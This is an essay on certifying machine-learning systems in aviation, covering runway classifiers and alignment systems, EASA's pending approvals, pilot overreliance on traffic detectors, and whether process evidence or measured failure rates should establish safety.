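Researchers have worked through the certification process for several systems without obtaining an approval. *Runway Sign Classifier* first prepared evidence for level D and then for level C, where it used two dissimilar networks so that a mistake in one need not mislead the pilot. This argument is reasonable for a failure condition of moderate severity, but it depends on how often both networks misread the same sign. Durand and colleagues also placed their runway detector at level C.

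One American study goes further. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) constructs a safety argument for a level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. It uses the Overarching Properties, three general conditions that regulators and industry devised as a possible alternative to detailed standards:

1. Intent: the engineers' definition of what the system should do is correct and complete.
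2. Correctness: the system does what that definition requires in foreseeable conditions.
3. Innocuity: anything in the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

An applicant supports each condition with premises and evidence. This suits a neural network better than a rule that every line of code must trace to a requirement, but the premises raise the same difficulties. To establish intent, engineers must define a runway well enough. To establish correctness, they need to show that the network performs adequately throughout its domain, which at level A again involves the 10^-9 target. No authority has approved the alignment system, which is a test case for the method.

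The first approvals were supposed to be for simpler tasks. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named two candidates for approval within twelve months. One warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of the runway, as the Lufthansa crew did at Warsaw, and the other detects traffic.

There was no sign of either approval in September 2026. That month, EASA described AI for assisting aircrew as something industry was exploring, and named no approved system. At its conference, it was judging ten finalists in a competition for AI projects. AVweb reported that one finalist was a cockpit aid that organises information and compares options, and that its maker stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

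A traffic detector's severity class would depend on how pilots use it. If they keep looking out as carefully as before, losing the detector returns them to normal practice. But EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much. For example, pilots who overlook one dangerous aircraft in ten on their own might come to rely on a detector that misses a third of such aircraft, and begin to overlook four in ten themselves. If the misses are independent, pilots and detector together would miss about 13 per cent, more than the pilots missed alone. Classing the detector as a minor aid therefore requires evidence about the pilots as well as the network.

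### Process evidence or a measured failure rate?

The regulators' drafts do not settle how much weight a measured failure rate should carry. One view is that disciplined development should be enough, because authorities have never required a failure rate for flight software. Supporters of this view can point out that requiring one for learned components would hold them to a test that the software in today's airliners could not pass. The requirement might also encourage developers to choose convenient test data.

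The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other system in civil aviation. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Applied strictly, this condition would exclude most neural networks, however rarely they failed. The association's concern is a good reason to require records that investigators can use after an accident, but a system can be understandable and still be unreliable.

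Learned components differ from ordinary software in how developers treat known errors. Developers normally correct any mistake that testing reveals in a conventional flight-control program before release. They claim no failure rate because they know of no remaining mistakes that matter. Developers of a runway detector may know that it misses some runways in their test set and still consider it finished, because retraining would remove some misses and introduce others. Those misses are part of the detector's expected behaviour, so a safety assessment is incomplete without their frequency.

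Process evidence is also not enough to tell a good network from a mediocre one. Two teams could document their data equally well and follow the same training procedure, yet one network could miss 0.1 per cent of runways and the other 1 per cent, and only testing would show the difference.

These reasons strengthen the opposite view, that a statistical component needs a statistical claim. But a measured rate means little if developers tuned the network on the test images, labelled them carelessly or left out a common kind of weather. EASA therefore asks for evidence about the development process as well as statistical evidence, as Durand and colleagues reported.

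At level C, evidence from a trial and evidence from the development process can support each other, because the trial can check whether the process produced the intended result. At level A, no feasible trial can check this, so confidence would have to come mainly from the process's track record. Learning assurance has no track record yet. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an assessor with no other evidence would give the first system developed this way an even chance of being as reliable as intended.
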